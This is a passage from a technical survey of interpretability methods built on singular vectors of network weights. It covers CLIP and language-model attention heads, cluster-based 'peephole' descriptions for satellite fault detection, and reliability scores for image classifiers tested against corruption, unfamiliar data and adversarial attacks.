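*From Weights to Concepts* replaces the list of nearest tokens with a weighted combination of concepts. CLIP places images and captions in a shared space, so text can describe the directions that its image encoder writes. The main analysis covers the last four layers of a 24-layer encoder, which have 4,096 components between them (4 layers × 16 heads × 64). For each component, the method works as follows:

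1. Take the direction that the head writes, and pass it through the encoder's final normalisation and projection into the shared space.
2. Subtract the average image embedding, because images and text occupy separate regions of that space.
3. Choose the most similar concept from ConceptNet, a collection of more than 1.3 million words and phrases.
4. Add further concepts one at a time. Each should match the part of the vector that the earlier ones leave unexplained, and should also resemble the concepts already chosen.

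Each published example lists five concepts. Those for the first component of one head in the last layer include "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Those for a component four layers from the end include "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos", so this component seems to represent the number two rather than a kind of object.

The rule in step 4 is a compromise between coherence and accurate reconstruction. Listing the nearest concepts gave coherent descriptions, but even 50 of them reconstructed the vectors poorly. Choosing concepts only for reconstruction gave a closer match but less coherent descriptions. No version reconstructed every vector perfectly, and the match was worse in earlier layers. As with GPT-2, this could be partly because the final projection suits the last layer best.

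Many heads again had a theme. Heads in the last layer specialised in colours, materials, people or letters, and one in the layer before specialised in locations. The directions that a component reads and writes often represented different concepts within the same theme. In the colour head, one component reads orange and writes purple, and another reads yellow and writes blue. Similar themes appeared in three other CLIP models of different sizes and designs.

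The method, which the paper calls data-free, takes its directions from the weights alone, but the average image embedding in step 2 comes from CC12M, a large set of captioned images.

The researchers also checked the descriptions against activations. For each component, they found the CC12M images whose class token, at the same layer, was most similar to the direction the head writes. They then asked a vision-language model whether these images fitted the component's description. Agreement was high, especially in the last layer, so real images do vary along these directions as the descriptions suggest. However, the class token also contains the contributions of all the earlier blocks, so a match doesn't show that this particular head wrote the feature.

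Editing the components provides that link. The Waterbirds test set shows birds against backgrounds that do not match their natural habitats, and CLIP often relies on the background. The researchers used a language model to pick out the components whose descriptions concerned backgrounds or locations, then set those components' singular values to zero.

| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
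|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random components removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen from activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background components removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The names were therefore accurate enough to predict which components caused errors. Removing individual components worked only slightly better than removing whole heads, so much of the benefit may come from a few heads that specialise in backgrounds.

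A second edit, meant to suppress violent and sexual content, had much less effect. It was tested by how often an unsafe image or caption returned the matching safe item in the top ten results. The edit raised this rate from 38.9% to 40.4% for images and from 29.3% to 29.5% for captions. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 62.3% and 46.3%. Either the components' names left out much of the unsafe content, or the model also processes it outside the edited heads.

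### Explaining components from the text that activates them

*Rethinking Contextualization* starts from activations instead. The researchers took the top three singular vectors of the QK and OV matrices for every head in Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model with 512 heads. They searched 5 million tokens of text for the activations with the largest coordinates at each end of each vector. An automated system then wrote an explanation based on the 16 strongest examples. To score the explanation, the system used it to predict which of 28 examples activated the feature, where eight did and the other 20 were random examples that did not.

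The score, F1, combines the share of predicted examples that are correct with the share of correct examples that the system finds. Perfect predictions score 1. The paper gives 0.143 as the score for random predictions, although picking eight of the 28 examples at random would score about 0.29 on average.

One head in layer 11 shows how a head's components can work together. Its second QK component responds to words about festivals, especially Christmas, on the receiving side (F1 = 0.96) and to months, holidays and seasonal events on the source side (F1 = 1.00). One of the OV matrix's reading directions responds to pumpkin spice and Halloween (F1 = 0.96). When "pumpkin" follows "Halloween", the head attends strongly from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" and can copy Halloween-related information. Setting the singular value of the second QK component to zero weakened this attention. The head also has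 singular vectors that the paper describes as "position localization", so it does more than process Halloween-related text.

These are selected examples, and many other components scored zero. The paper suggests that the components that scored zero may represent something too abstract to explain with particular words. It also warns that high scores do not prove a direction is meaningful, because earlier research found that the same kind of system produces plausible explanations even for random features. Scoring random directions from the same layers would show how much the singular vectors add. The test on the word "pumpkin" is more convincing than the F1 scores, but it covers only one component.

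A broader experiment compared the leading components with how much information a word carries. The researchers inserted 800 words into 150 questions and measured each word's information by how far it moved the model's answers from the average over all the words. Famous names such as "Newton" moved the answers more than common first names did. To get each word's coordinates, they projected its activation onto the top three singular vectors, took absolute values, and weighted these by the singular values. Words that carried more information generally had larger coordinates, especially along the directions a head uses to identify a source token and read from it. The leading components therefore seem to give more weight to specific words than to general ones as sources of information, even where no single topic describes the components.

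### When a singular vector matches a feature

These studies do not explain why a head's singular vectors should match meaningful features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examine this question for QK matrices in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They begin with a small artificial model in which the features are visible, because nobody knows the true features of a real model.

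Each token in this model is a sum of feature vectors. The model learns to recover the features from the sum, and a single attention head learns to attend when the receiving token contains one particular feature and the source token contains another. After training with 20 features in ten dimensions, the QK matrix had one large singular value, whose left singular vector matched the receiving token's feature and whose right singular vector matched the source token's. In a larger model with 20 such feature pairs, every paired feature matched a singular vector, and stronger target attention gave larger singular values.

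This was possible because both the matrix and the features changed. The singular vectors turned towards the features, and the features that mattered to the head became perpendicular to the others, which makes them easier to recover from a sum. Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, so they couldn't have matched several features at once without this second change.

Franco and colleagues also derive the directions mathematically. Let the columns of X be all the features that can occur in the receiving token, and let x₁ be the one that matters. The learned left singular vector is then proportional to

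(XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁

with a matching formula for the right singular vector. If the features spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector equals x₁, up to scale. Otherwise the two can differ. Suppose that there are only two features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives (1, −0.75), or (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to length one. This direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 to x₁, but it is perpendicular to x₂, so the head can detect the first feature without responding to the second.

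A singular vector can therefore be a good detector for a feature without pointing in the feature's direction. This is another reason to be careful with lists of nearest tokens, which show where the detector points but not necessarily what activates it. The proof also assumes that the target attention comes from a matrix of exactly this form, so it shows that training would recover such a detector, but not that real tasks require one.

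Real features are far from evenly spread. Franco and colleagues estimated the unevenness in GPT-2 using directions that a sparse autoencoder learned from activations. Their measure, which is zero for perfectly even features, ranged from 10 to 55 across layers, while their guarantee of approximate alignment requires values below 0.5. In the artificial model, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 for values up to 50, so alignment can hold even when the guarantee doesn't apply. But that test stretched the features along only one random direction, which is simpler than the unevenness in a real network.

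When the head had to respond to more pairs of features than it had dimensions, the least important pairs shared the component with the smallest singular value. The other components mostly had one pair each. If real heads behave the same way, their weakest components should be the hardest to interpret.

### Which components determine attention in real models

If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and each feature aligns with a singular vector, then a few components should account for most of the attention score. Franco and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M by projecting activations onto the QK singular vectors and calculating each component's contribution to the score. They used prompts from a standard task in which the model must identify which of two people receives something.

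They compared the score for the attended token with the average score for the other tokens, because only differences between scores affect attention. In most of the heads they examined, a few components were enough to account for this difference. In Pythia, the typical number was one to four, and it fell during training. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the contributions spread over many components. The concentration in a few components therefore depends on the directions of the singular vectors, not just on a few large singular values.

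The count can make a head look simpler than it is, because contributions can be negative. If four components contribute 5, 2, −3 and −2, the total is 2. The first component alone exceeds that, so the count is one, although removing any of the other three would change the score substantially. The experiment shows that real activations use a small number of components at a time, as one would expect if the components matched features, but it doesn't identify what they represent.

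### Where the findings agree and disagree

The studies differ in whether they examined only weights or also projected activations.

| Study | Matrices and models | Evidence about the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Millidge and Black | OV and MLP, GPT-2 | Weights only for the descriptions; some edits tested on text |
| *Measuring Affinity* | Whole head spaces, GPT2-small | Weights only for the token lists |
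| *From Weights to Concepts* | OV, CLIP | Names from weights; checks with image activations and edits |
| *Rethinking Contextualization* | QK and OV, Llama 3.2-1B | Activations projected onto the top three singular vectors |
| Franco and colleagues | QK, GPT-2 and Pythia | Activations projected onto all the singular vectors |

In the later layers of GPT-2 and CLIP, leading OV components often represent topics or visual attributes, and the components of one head tend to share a theme. Other components respond to classes of tokens, such as years, pronouns or word fragments. There is less evidence for directions that represent position. Franco and colleagues found one in their artificial model after adding rotary position embeddings and training the head to use a feature whose effect depended on distance. Many language models have attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention despite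 carrying little information. *Rethinking Contextualization* removes the sink from its plot of attention scores for the "pumpkin" example, so the plot can't show whether a leading component produces the sink.

The first component mostly separates frequent tokens from rare ones in GPT-2, while in CLIP it often has a specific meaning, such as red or winter. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the CLIP study subtracts an average embedding before naming a direction, and Millidge and Black did not. The models also process different inputs, so subtracting an average embedding in GPT-2 as well would be a useful test.

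*Rethinking Contextualization* explains only the three largest components of QK matrices, but Franco and colleagues found that the biggest contributions to attention often came from components with some of the smallest singular values. This may be because some large components respond almost equally to every source token. Suppose two source tokens both have a coordinate of 2 along a component with σ = 10, but have coordinates of 3 and 0 along a component with σ = 1. If the receiving token's coordinate is 1 along both components, the scores are 23 and 20. Without the usual division by the square root of the head's size, the first token gets about 95% of the attention. The weaker component causes the entire difference, because the stronger one adds 20 to both scores.

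For a QK matrix, it is therefore better to rank components by how much their contributions vary between source tokens than by their singular values, although this ranking can change between prompts.

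## From encodings to labelled descriptions and reliability scores

The University of Bologna group interprets whole encodings rather than single components, so individual directions don't need meanings of their own. They cluster corevectors that lie close together, check which labelled examples fall into each cluster, and describe a new input by the labels of the clusters it resembles, a description they call a peephole. For classifiers, they also compare the peepholes of several layers with the network's prediction to judge whether the prediction is reliable.

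### The peephole pipeline

The pipeline starts from the corevectors of a set of examples at one layer. Capelli and colleagues and Manovi then take these steps:

1. Standardise each coordinate of the corevectors.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture with C clusters. Each cluster i has a weight φᵢ, a centre μᵢ and a covariance matrix Kᵢ.
3. For a new corevector v, multiply each cluster's weight by its bell-shaped density at v, which gives γᵢ(v). Divide by the total to get the membership dᵢ = γᵢ(v) / Σⱼ γⱼ(v). The memberships form a vector d that sums to 1.
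4. Build a table U from labelled examples. The labels, or tags, can be image classes, types of fault or anything else that people can recognise. The entry for tag t and cluster i is the share of the examples in cluster i that have tag t, so each column of U sums to 1.
5. Compute the peephole p = Ud.

Each entry of p estimates how likely the input is to have a particular tag, given the clusters it falls into.

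Suppose there are two clusters and two tags, "cat" and "dog". Cats make up 90% of the first cluster and 30% of the second, and dogs make up the rest. For an input with d = (0.8, 0.2), the entry for "cat" is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.78, and the entry for "dog" is 0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.7 = 0.22. The peephole is therefore (0.78, 0.22).

Because p is a weighted average of the columns of U, no tag can score higher than its largest share in any cluster. In this example, "dog" can never score above 0.7, even for a picture that shows only a dog.

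Real memberships are often more uneven than (0.8, 0.2), because the evidence from separate coordinates multiplies. If each of 50 uncorrelated coordinates favours one cluster over another by a factor of 1.5, the combined factor is about 600 million. The peephole is then almost a copy of one column of U, so its precision depends on how many examples that column summarises. With about 29 training images per cluster, as in Manovi's settings for VGG16's Conv1_2 layer, one image changes a share by more than three percentage points.

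Dividing by the total density also hides how far an input is from all the clusters. Consider two equally weighted clusters on a line, with centres at −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An input at 1, the centre of the second cluster, has a membership of 0.88 in it. An input at 10 is far from both clusters, but its membership in the second is above 0.99999999 because the first is even further away. A peephole can therefore indicate the most certainty for an input unlike anything in the training data.

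Human labels also enter the pipeline through the table U, which the studies fill in differently. In their 2025 paper, Capelli and colleagues count the correct labels of the training images, whereas Barrancos uses the labels that the network assigns. If a cluster contains ten images that the network labels as dogs, and four of them are really cats, the share for "dog" is 0.6 with the correct labels and 1 with the network's labels. The two methods give nearly the same table when the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly.

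### Naming faults on a satellite

Capelli and colleagues' 2026 study uses data from a European Space Agency Earth-observation satellite. The satellite controls its orientation with four motor-driven flywheels, called reaction wheels. Four measurements from each wheel give 16 telemetry channels. The fault detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input is a window of 16 successive readings from every channel. The researchers trained the autoencoder on 850,000 windows from normal operation, so a large reconstruction error suggests a fault.

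The alarm threshold is set to keep the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. When a window triggers an alarm, the pipeline extracts a peephole from the dense layer that produces the autoencoder's compressed representation. It keeps 50 of this layer's 256 components and fits 50 clusters.

To get labelled examples, the researchers added five types of synthetic fault to normal data:

- **Noise:** random values added to every reading in a channel.
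- **Offset:** a constant added to every reading.
- **Impulse:** a spike at one reading.
- **Step:** a constant added to only the first or last eight readings.
- **Rotation:** a random rotation of the channel's 16 readings, treated as a vector.

In one version of the data the fault affected all 16 channels, and in the other it affected only the channels of one wheel. The autoencoder detected almost all of these faults, with an AUC of 1 for faults in all channels and at least 0.97 for faults in a single wheel. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty window gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, and random guessing gives 0.5. However, the researchers made each disturbance as strong as the signal itself, so these results are weak evidence of how well the autoencoder detects small faults.

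The peepholes identified the type of fault well when it affected every channel, except that they partly confused rotations with noise and steps. When the fault affected only one wheel, they separated the types less clearly, confusing rotations with noise and offsets with steps. These last two confusions make sense because a random rotation shifts the readings in a random direction, much as noise does, and a step is an offset that covers half the window.

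Identifying the faulty wheel was harder. With the wheels as tags, the peepholes recognised noise and impulses on all four wheels, but for the other fault types they tended to indicate the first wheel, whichever wheel was faulty. Capelli and colleagues interpret this as a bias in the autoencoder and present finding such biases as one use of the method.

The bias could also come from the pipeline. Truncation discards up to 206 of the layer's components, and some of these might distinguish the wheels. The clusters might also follow the type of fault more closely than its location. Repeating the analysis with the layer's full output would help show whether the autoencoder itself fails to distinguish the wheels.

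The researchers also applied the pipeline to a real anomaly that experts had found in the test data. The peepholes indicated an offset or a step, which matched the trend in the telemetry. Manovi describes a similar result from a smaller autoencoder with κ = 6 and five clusters. These examples are encouraging but cover very few real events. The tags are limited to the five synthetic types and the entries of a peephole always sum to 1, so the pipeline has to describe any new type of fault as a mixture of known ones.

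### Deciding when to trust an alarm

Manovi also proposes a rule for when a spacecraft should act on an alarm without waiting for instructions from the ground. The rule raises an alarm only if both the anomaly score A and a separate confidence score R exceed their thresholds. If A is high but R is low, the spacecraft should record more data and hand control to people on the ground as soon as possible.

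The proposed confidence scores fit this rule poorly. The simplest one is the share of normal windows with a higher reconstruction error than the current window. If only 0.1% of normal windows exceed the alarm threshold, any window that triggers the alarm has a confidence of at most 0.001. The rule would then suppress every alarm unless the confidence threshold was even lower.

Another version measures how close the corevector is to those of normal windows. This restores the distance information that the memberships discard, but it has a similar problem, because a real fault is likely to push the corevector away from the normal ones. To support the rule, a confidence score would have to measure whether the detector is working, separately from whether the telemetry looks normal.

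### Agreement at a single layer

For classifiers, Manovi starts with a simpler check at one layer near the output, using as many clusters as there are classes. Clustering-network accordance (CNA) is 1 if the cluster nearest to an image's corevector matches the network's prediction, and 0 otherwise. This requires pairing each cluster with a class, for example the most common label in that cluster.

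A second measure, CNA with high confidence (CNA-HC), expresses how strongly the layer supports the prediction. It converts the distances d₁, d₂, … from the corevector to the cluster centres into scores that sum to 1:

sᵢ = exp(−dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

CNA-HC is the score of the cluster paired with the predicted class, and a user can choose to trust only predictions for which it exceeds a threshold. (The d here are distances, not the memberships of the later pipeline.)

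Manovi tested both measures on the second-to-last layer of VGG8b. For most images in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the network was right and the cluster agreed with it. Disagreements mostly involved similar classes, such as cats and dogs or shirts and tops, and Gaussian mixtures agreed with the network more often than the other clustering methods did. High agreement is unsurprising this close to the output, because the final layer only has to separate classes that are already well grouped. A misclassified image can still have a CNA of 1 if its activation lies in the wrong class's cluster, so the measure checks consistency and can miss the network's most decisive errors.

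Manovi tested CNA-HC by gradually blending an image of one class into an image of another. In a blend from a sandal to a coat, the network's output switched abruptly when the coat made up about 40–50% of the mixture, whereas the cluster-based scores changed smoothly and began to fall earlier. Manovi concludes that the clusters reveal ambiguity that the network's output does not show.

The smoothness depends partly on the scale of the distances, however. Distances of 1 and 3 give scores of 0.88 and 0.12, but distances of 10 and 30 give almost exactly 1 and 0. Temperature scaling, a common adjustment that divides the network's class scores by a constant before the softmax, would also make the network's output change more smoothly. A fair comparison would adjust both methods this way and then test which better predicts errors.

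### Maps across layers

A single layer can't show whether the evidence for a class built up steadily through the network. Capelli and colleagues (2025) therefore compute a peephole at each of M layers and place them side by side. With image classes as tags, the result is a table with one row per class and one column per layer, which they call a classification map. When the rows represent broader concepts, Manovi calls it a conceptogram. For CIFAR-100, the map has 100 rows, with 13 columns for VGG16 and 25 for ViT-B16.

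Barrancos applied the idea to MobileNetV2 to find out whether such a compressed network still has an internal organisation that people can interpret. Barrancos also compared how many classes and clusters each layer covered, to choose which layers to examine. The thesis shows maps for correct, incorrect and low-confidence predictions of trees and flowers from CIFAR-100, and maps with the dataset's broader categories. Barrancos concludes that the maps trace how class-related concepts develop and give a practical way to assess predictions. The thesis provides example maps and no table of detection scores, so it shows that the method can run on a compact network but not how often it would catch an error.

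Manovi's examples show what a map can add to a predicted label. For an image of a sunflower, the evidence in ViT-B16 gradually concentrated on the correct class, with a fainter trace for "bee". The typical sunflower map has the same trace, which Manovi attributes to photographs of flowers with insects on them. For an image of a boy, VGG16's earlier layers also supported "baby", "girl" and "man".

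To turn a map into a reliability score, Capelli and colleagues first build a prototype for each class. They add up the maps of training images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence, then rescale each column to sum to 1. The score for a new image is the cosine similarity between its map G and the prototype P of the predicted class:

s = Σ PₗⱼGₗⱼ / (‖P‖ ‖G‖)

The sum runs over every class l and layer j, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Since no entry is negative, the score lies between 0 and 1.

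In this example, a network with two classes and two layers predicts "cat". The table gives the prototype and the maps of two images, with the share for "cat" first in each pair.

| Map | First layer | Second layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype for "cat" | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.1) | |
| Typical image | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 |
| Suspicious image | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.62 |

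The second image gets a lower score because its second layer supports "dog", although the network's final prediction is "cat".

The score gives more weight to layers whose evidence is concentrated on a few classes. With 100 classes, a column's squared length ranges from 0.01, when its evidence is spread evenly, to 1, when all of it falls on one class. Early layers' evidence usually covers many classes, so they have little influence, and the last few layers largely determine the result. Both networks' maps also include the final classification layer, whose input leads directly to the prediction. Capelli and colleagues acknowledge that this layer influences their results. Recomputing the score without it would show how much the earlier layers contribute.

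### Detection results

Capelli and colleagues and Manovi test the score with VGG16 and ViT-B16 on CIFAR-100, in four situations:

- **Misclassification:** separating correct predictions from errors on ordinary test images.
- **Corruption:** separating clean images from versions with blur, noise or similar damage, at five levels of severity.
- **Unfamiliar data:** separating CIFAR-100 images from pictures of scenes (Places365) or house numbers (SVHN).
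- **Adversarial attacks:** separating clean images from versions with tiny changes that make the network misclassify them.

Two of the attacks, the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), take repeated small steps that increase the network's error. The other two, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, search for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

The main competing method is softmax confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class. Feature squeezing filters the image in several ways and measures how much the network's output changes. The Mahalanobis detector models each class's activations as a Gaussian distribution at several layers and measures an input's distance from these distributions. A small classifier, trained on normal and abnormal examples, then combines the layers' results. The version in the table trains this classifier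 on the same kind of abnormal input it has to detect.

Manovi reports these AUCs, with VGG16 first and ViT-B16 second in each cell:

| Test | Map score | Softmax confidence | Feature squeezing | Mahalanobis, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.85 | – |
| Mildest corruption | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| Severest corruption | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.75 / 0.78 |
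| Places365 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| SVHN | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.95 |
| BIM attack | 0.99 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.57 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.82 |
| PGD attack | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.63 / 0.59 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.98 |

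For ordinary errors, softmax confidence does better than the map score on both networks and requires no extra computation. The map score is also not a calibrated probability. Capelli and colleagues find that it is underconfident, because accuracy rises steadily with the score but is higher than the score itself.

The map score does best on corrupted images. Its lead over softmax confidence shrinks as the corruption becomes more severe, from 0.11 to 0.05 on VGG16 and from 0.10 to 0.06 on ViT-B16, although Manovi writes that it grows. This test counts every corrupted image as a case to detect, even if the network still classifies it correctly. In one of Manovi's examples, corruption lowers the map score from about 0.85 to 0.75, while the prediction stays the same and softmax confidence only falls from 1.00 to 0.9999. The lower map score is useful here if the user wants to detect unusual images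 rather than wrong answers.

The Mahalanobis detector is best at detecting unfamiliar data from Places365, but it was trained on examples from that dataset. Capelli and colleagues also trained it on one unfamiliar dataset and tested it on the other. On ViT-B16, its AUC for Places365 fell from 0.99 to 0.03, which means it ranked almost every unfamiliar image as more normal than the familiar ones. The map score needs no unfamiliar examples, which is an advantage when nobody knows what kind of unusual input to expect.

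A simpler Mahalanobis detector avoids this problem on one of the two networks. It uses only the activations just before the final class scores, so it has no layers to combine. In Capelli and colleagues' tests on ViT-B16, it reached 0.97 for Places365 and 0.90 for SVHN, compared with 0.88 and 0.90 for the map score. On VGG16 it did much worse, with 0.69 and 0.45. So using many layers is not always necessary, and the best method depends on the network.

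### Two sets of results for the same attacks

The map score improves most over softmax confidence on BIM and PGD. These attacks make the network highly confident in the wrong class, so softmax confidence detects them no better than chance. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool stop soon after the prediction changes, which leaves the network with low confidence, so softmax confidence detects them well. The map score can detect both kinds of attack if some layers still support the original class, or at least don't match the new class's prototype.

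How large the gain is on VGG16 is uncertain, because Capelli and colleagues' 2025 paper reports much lower AUCs for the same score:

| Network | Source | BIM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Manovi | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| VGG16 | Capelli and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| ViT-B16 | Manovi | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B16 | Capelli and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

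In the 2025 paper, feature squeezing does better than the map score on three of the four attacks on VGG16, including BIM, where feature squeezing has an AUC of 0.89. On ViT-B16, the map score does better on three of the four.

The attacks may differ between the two sources. Capelli and colleagues report that BIM succeeded on 84% of the images that VGG16 had classified correctly, whereas Manovi tuned all the attacks to succeed 95–98% of the time. But the rival methods' results for BIM on VGG16 are nearly the same in both sources, with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.87 for feature squeezing and 0.78 in both for the Mahalanobis detector. Different attacks would probably have affected these methods too, so it seems more likely that the researchers configured the map score differently. Until someone reproduces the 0.99, it is better read as the top of a range that starts at 0.78.

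Manovi's thesis also reports conflicting scores for one attacked image. Its map score under PGD is about 0.28 in the main text but 0.72 in the appendix. The two scores under BIM, 0.41 and 0.42, are close.

### Using one threshold for everything

An AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a working system has to choose one, usually without knowing what kind of problem will occur. Capelli and colleagues therefore set a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions on ordinary images, then measured how many problem inputs it also accepts (fewer is better).

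| Input | Map score, VGG16 | Softmax confidence, VGG16 | Feature squeezing, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified images | 63% | 65% | 76% |
| Mildest corruption | 79% | 81% | 84% |
| Severest corruption | 54% | 68% | 70% |
| Places365 | 44% | 50% | 67% |
| BIM attack | 77% | 82% | 28% |
| DeepFool attack | 36% | 19% | 67% |

Averaged over all the corruptions, unfamiliar datasets and attacks, the map score and feature squeezing each accept 60% of the problem inputs on VGG16, and softmax confidence accepts 63%. On ViT-B16, the map score accepts 53%, feature squeezing 57% and softmax confidence 60%. The map score is therefore the most consistent of the three, as Capelli and colleagues argue, but at this threshold it still accepts more than half of the inputs it should flag.

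In this comparison, the map score's advantage over softmax confidence grows with corruption, from 2 percentage points at the mildest level to 14 at the most severe, although Manovi's AUCs show a shrinking lead. An AUC depends on the whole range of scores, whereas this test depends only on how many corrupted images score below a fixed, low threshold.

### Cost

The 2.6 milliseconds that Manovi measured for VGG16 is long compared with the time the network itself takes on an H100. Capelli and colleagues report that computing the map score takes 2.82 times as long as running VGG16, so an image takes almost four times as long in total. For ViT-B16, the score takes 0.95 times as long as the network, which nearly doubles the total. Projecting the activations accounts for about 90% of the extra time on VGG16 and 60% on ViT-B16.

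Competing methods that use the output probabilities add less than 1% to the running time. Feature squeezing takes about 290 times as long as running VGG16 and 180 times as long as running ViT-B16, mainly because of one slow image filter. The Mahalanobis detector takes 25 and 47 times as long, respectively, because it computes gradients for every image. The map score therefore needs much less computation than the other methods that do well on BIM and PGD, but it still adds a substantial amount.

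The satellite pipeline needs much less computation because it runs on one dense layer, and only after an alarm. Projecting onto 50 components takes about a fifth of the multiplications that the layer needs to compute its 256 outputs.

### How much of this is unsupervised

Capelli and colleagues describe the map score as unsupervised, in the sense that it needs no examples of unfamiliar or attacked inputs. It still depends on labelled data. The table U uses the labels of the training images, and the prototypes need labels because they include only correctly classified images. The researchers also used labels to choose κ and the number of clusters.

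This requirement is modest for an image classifier, because the network already needed labels for training. It matters more for the satellite, whose autoencoder learned from normal data without fault labels. The researchers had to create labelled faults themselves, and how closely these synthetic faults match real ones limits how good the descriptions can be.

### What the detection results do not test

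The attacks in these experiments target only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the map score could also try to keep it high by including it in the gradient-based search that changes the prediction, since every step of the score, from the projection to the cosine similarity, is a smooth function of the activations. The attacker could also exploit the directions that truncation discards, because changes along them don't change a layer's corevector. Capelli and colleagues point out that attackers can evade methods such as feature squeezing, but neither they nor Manovi report an attack on their own score. Their argument that methods based on intermediate activations are more robust "by design" therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector.

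The experiments also do not show whether the singular vectors matter. Neither Capelli and colleagues nor Manovi replaces them with principal components or random directions while keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. Random directions would be a demanding comparison, because projecting points onto a few hundred of them roughly preserves the distances between points. If the activations already form useful clusters, a random projection might preserve them about as well as the SVD does.

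Other ways of describing activations can also reveal attacks. *Concept-SAE* (2025) computes concept scores with a sparse autoencoder, which learns its features from activations instead of taking them from the layer's weights. The scores had higher entropy, meaning they were less decisive, for incorrect predictions and attacked images. A simple threshold on the entropy detected a one-step attack better than several established methods, including feature squeezing. The attack and the datasets differ from those in the Bologna group's tests, so the results don't show which method is better. But because detection can work without the singular vectors of the weights, the map score's AUCs are evidence for the whole pipeline and not for its choice of directions.

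## Testing whether the encoding is faithful to the network

A detector can work well even if its encoding leaves out much of what the network computes, so good detection results are weak evidence of faithfulness. There are three separate claims to test:

- The encoding preserves the layer's output.
- The encoding preserves the network's behaviour, meaning its final output.
- The description of a component or cluster is correct.

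An encoding that preserves a layer's output exactly also preserves everything the network computes from that output. An encoding with even a small error may not, because the missing part may determine the prediction. The labels given to the encoding's components must be tested separately, since the encoding can preserve every prediction even if all of its labels are wrong. A correctly labelled component may also play no part in the task being studied.

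The output-error formula used earlier to choose κ tests the first claim. Manovi measures the agreement between clusters and predictions, but this doesn't settle any of the three claims, because clusters near the output can match the classes even if the encoding has lost most other information.

### Projecting the activation or truncating the matrix

For an ordinary dense layer, the effect on behaviour is easy to test. Let V_κ be the matrix whose columns are the first κ right singular vectors. The encoding of x is V_κᵀx, and V_κV_κᵀx is the part of x that the encoding describes. Passing only this part to the layer gives

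W V_κV_κᵀ x = W_κ x

where W_κ is W with only its first κ components. The equation holds because V_κV_κᵀ leaves the retained singular vectors unchanged and sends the others to zero. Running the network with W_κ in place of W therefore shows how it would behave if the layer received only what the encoding contains.

In the first worked example, the part of (3, 1, 5) along v₁ is (2, 2, 0). The original matrix maps this part to (8, 0), and the one-component matrix maps the full vector (3, 1, 5) to the same result.

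If the decomposition includes the biases, the substitution must too. With b = (0, 4), projecting [x; 1] onto the leading direction gives (0.33, −0.33, 0, 1.33), which changes the appended 1 to 1.33. The truncated matrix outputs (0, 6), as before. But passing only the first three numbers to the original layer, with its biases unchanged, gives (0, 4.67).

For a convolution in its flattened form, the equation applies to each patch separately. Neighbouring patches overlap, and their projections usually give different values for the same pixel, so no single projected image exists. One can still run the test by replacing the filters with their truncated versions.

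Substituting W_κ tests only the encoding. It does not measure the additional information lost in patch averages, cluster memberships and peepholes.

### Activations that several layers read

The equation also assumes that only one matrix uses x, but in a transformer, every later block reads the residual stream. Suppose the stream holds (3, 4) and one layer reads only the first number. Replacing (3, 4) with (3, 0) inside that layer doesn't change the layer's output, but making the same replacement in the stream removes the 4 for every later layer as well.

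Normalisation can introduce an error even for the layer that reads only the first number. Many language models divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is 3.54 for (3, 4) and 2.12 for (3, 0). The layer would therefore receive 3/2.12 = 1.41 instead of 3/3.54 = 0.85.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) shows how large this effect can be in Llama 2 13B, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. Cancedda computed the SVD of the unembedding matrix and split its right singular vectors into 20 bands of 256. The last band contains the directions that affect the token scores least.

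Filtering the stream after an early block raised the model's loss sharply unless the filter kept the last band. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Up to about block 20–25 of 40, removing directions that both the embedding and unembedding matrices amplify weakly was also more harmful than removing the same number of random directions.

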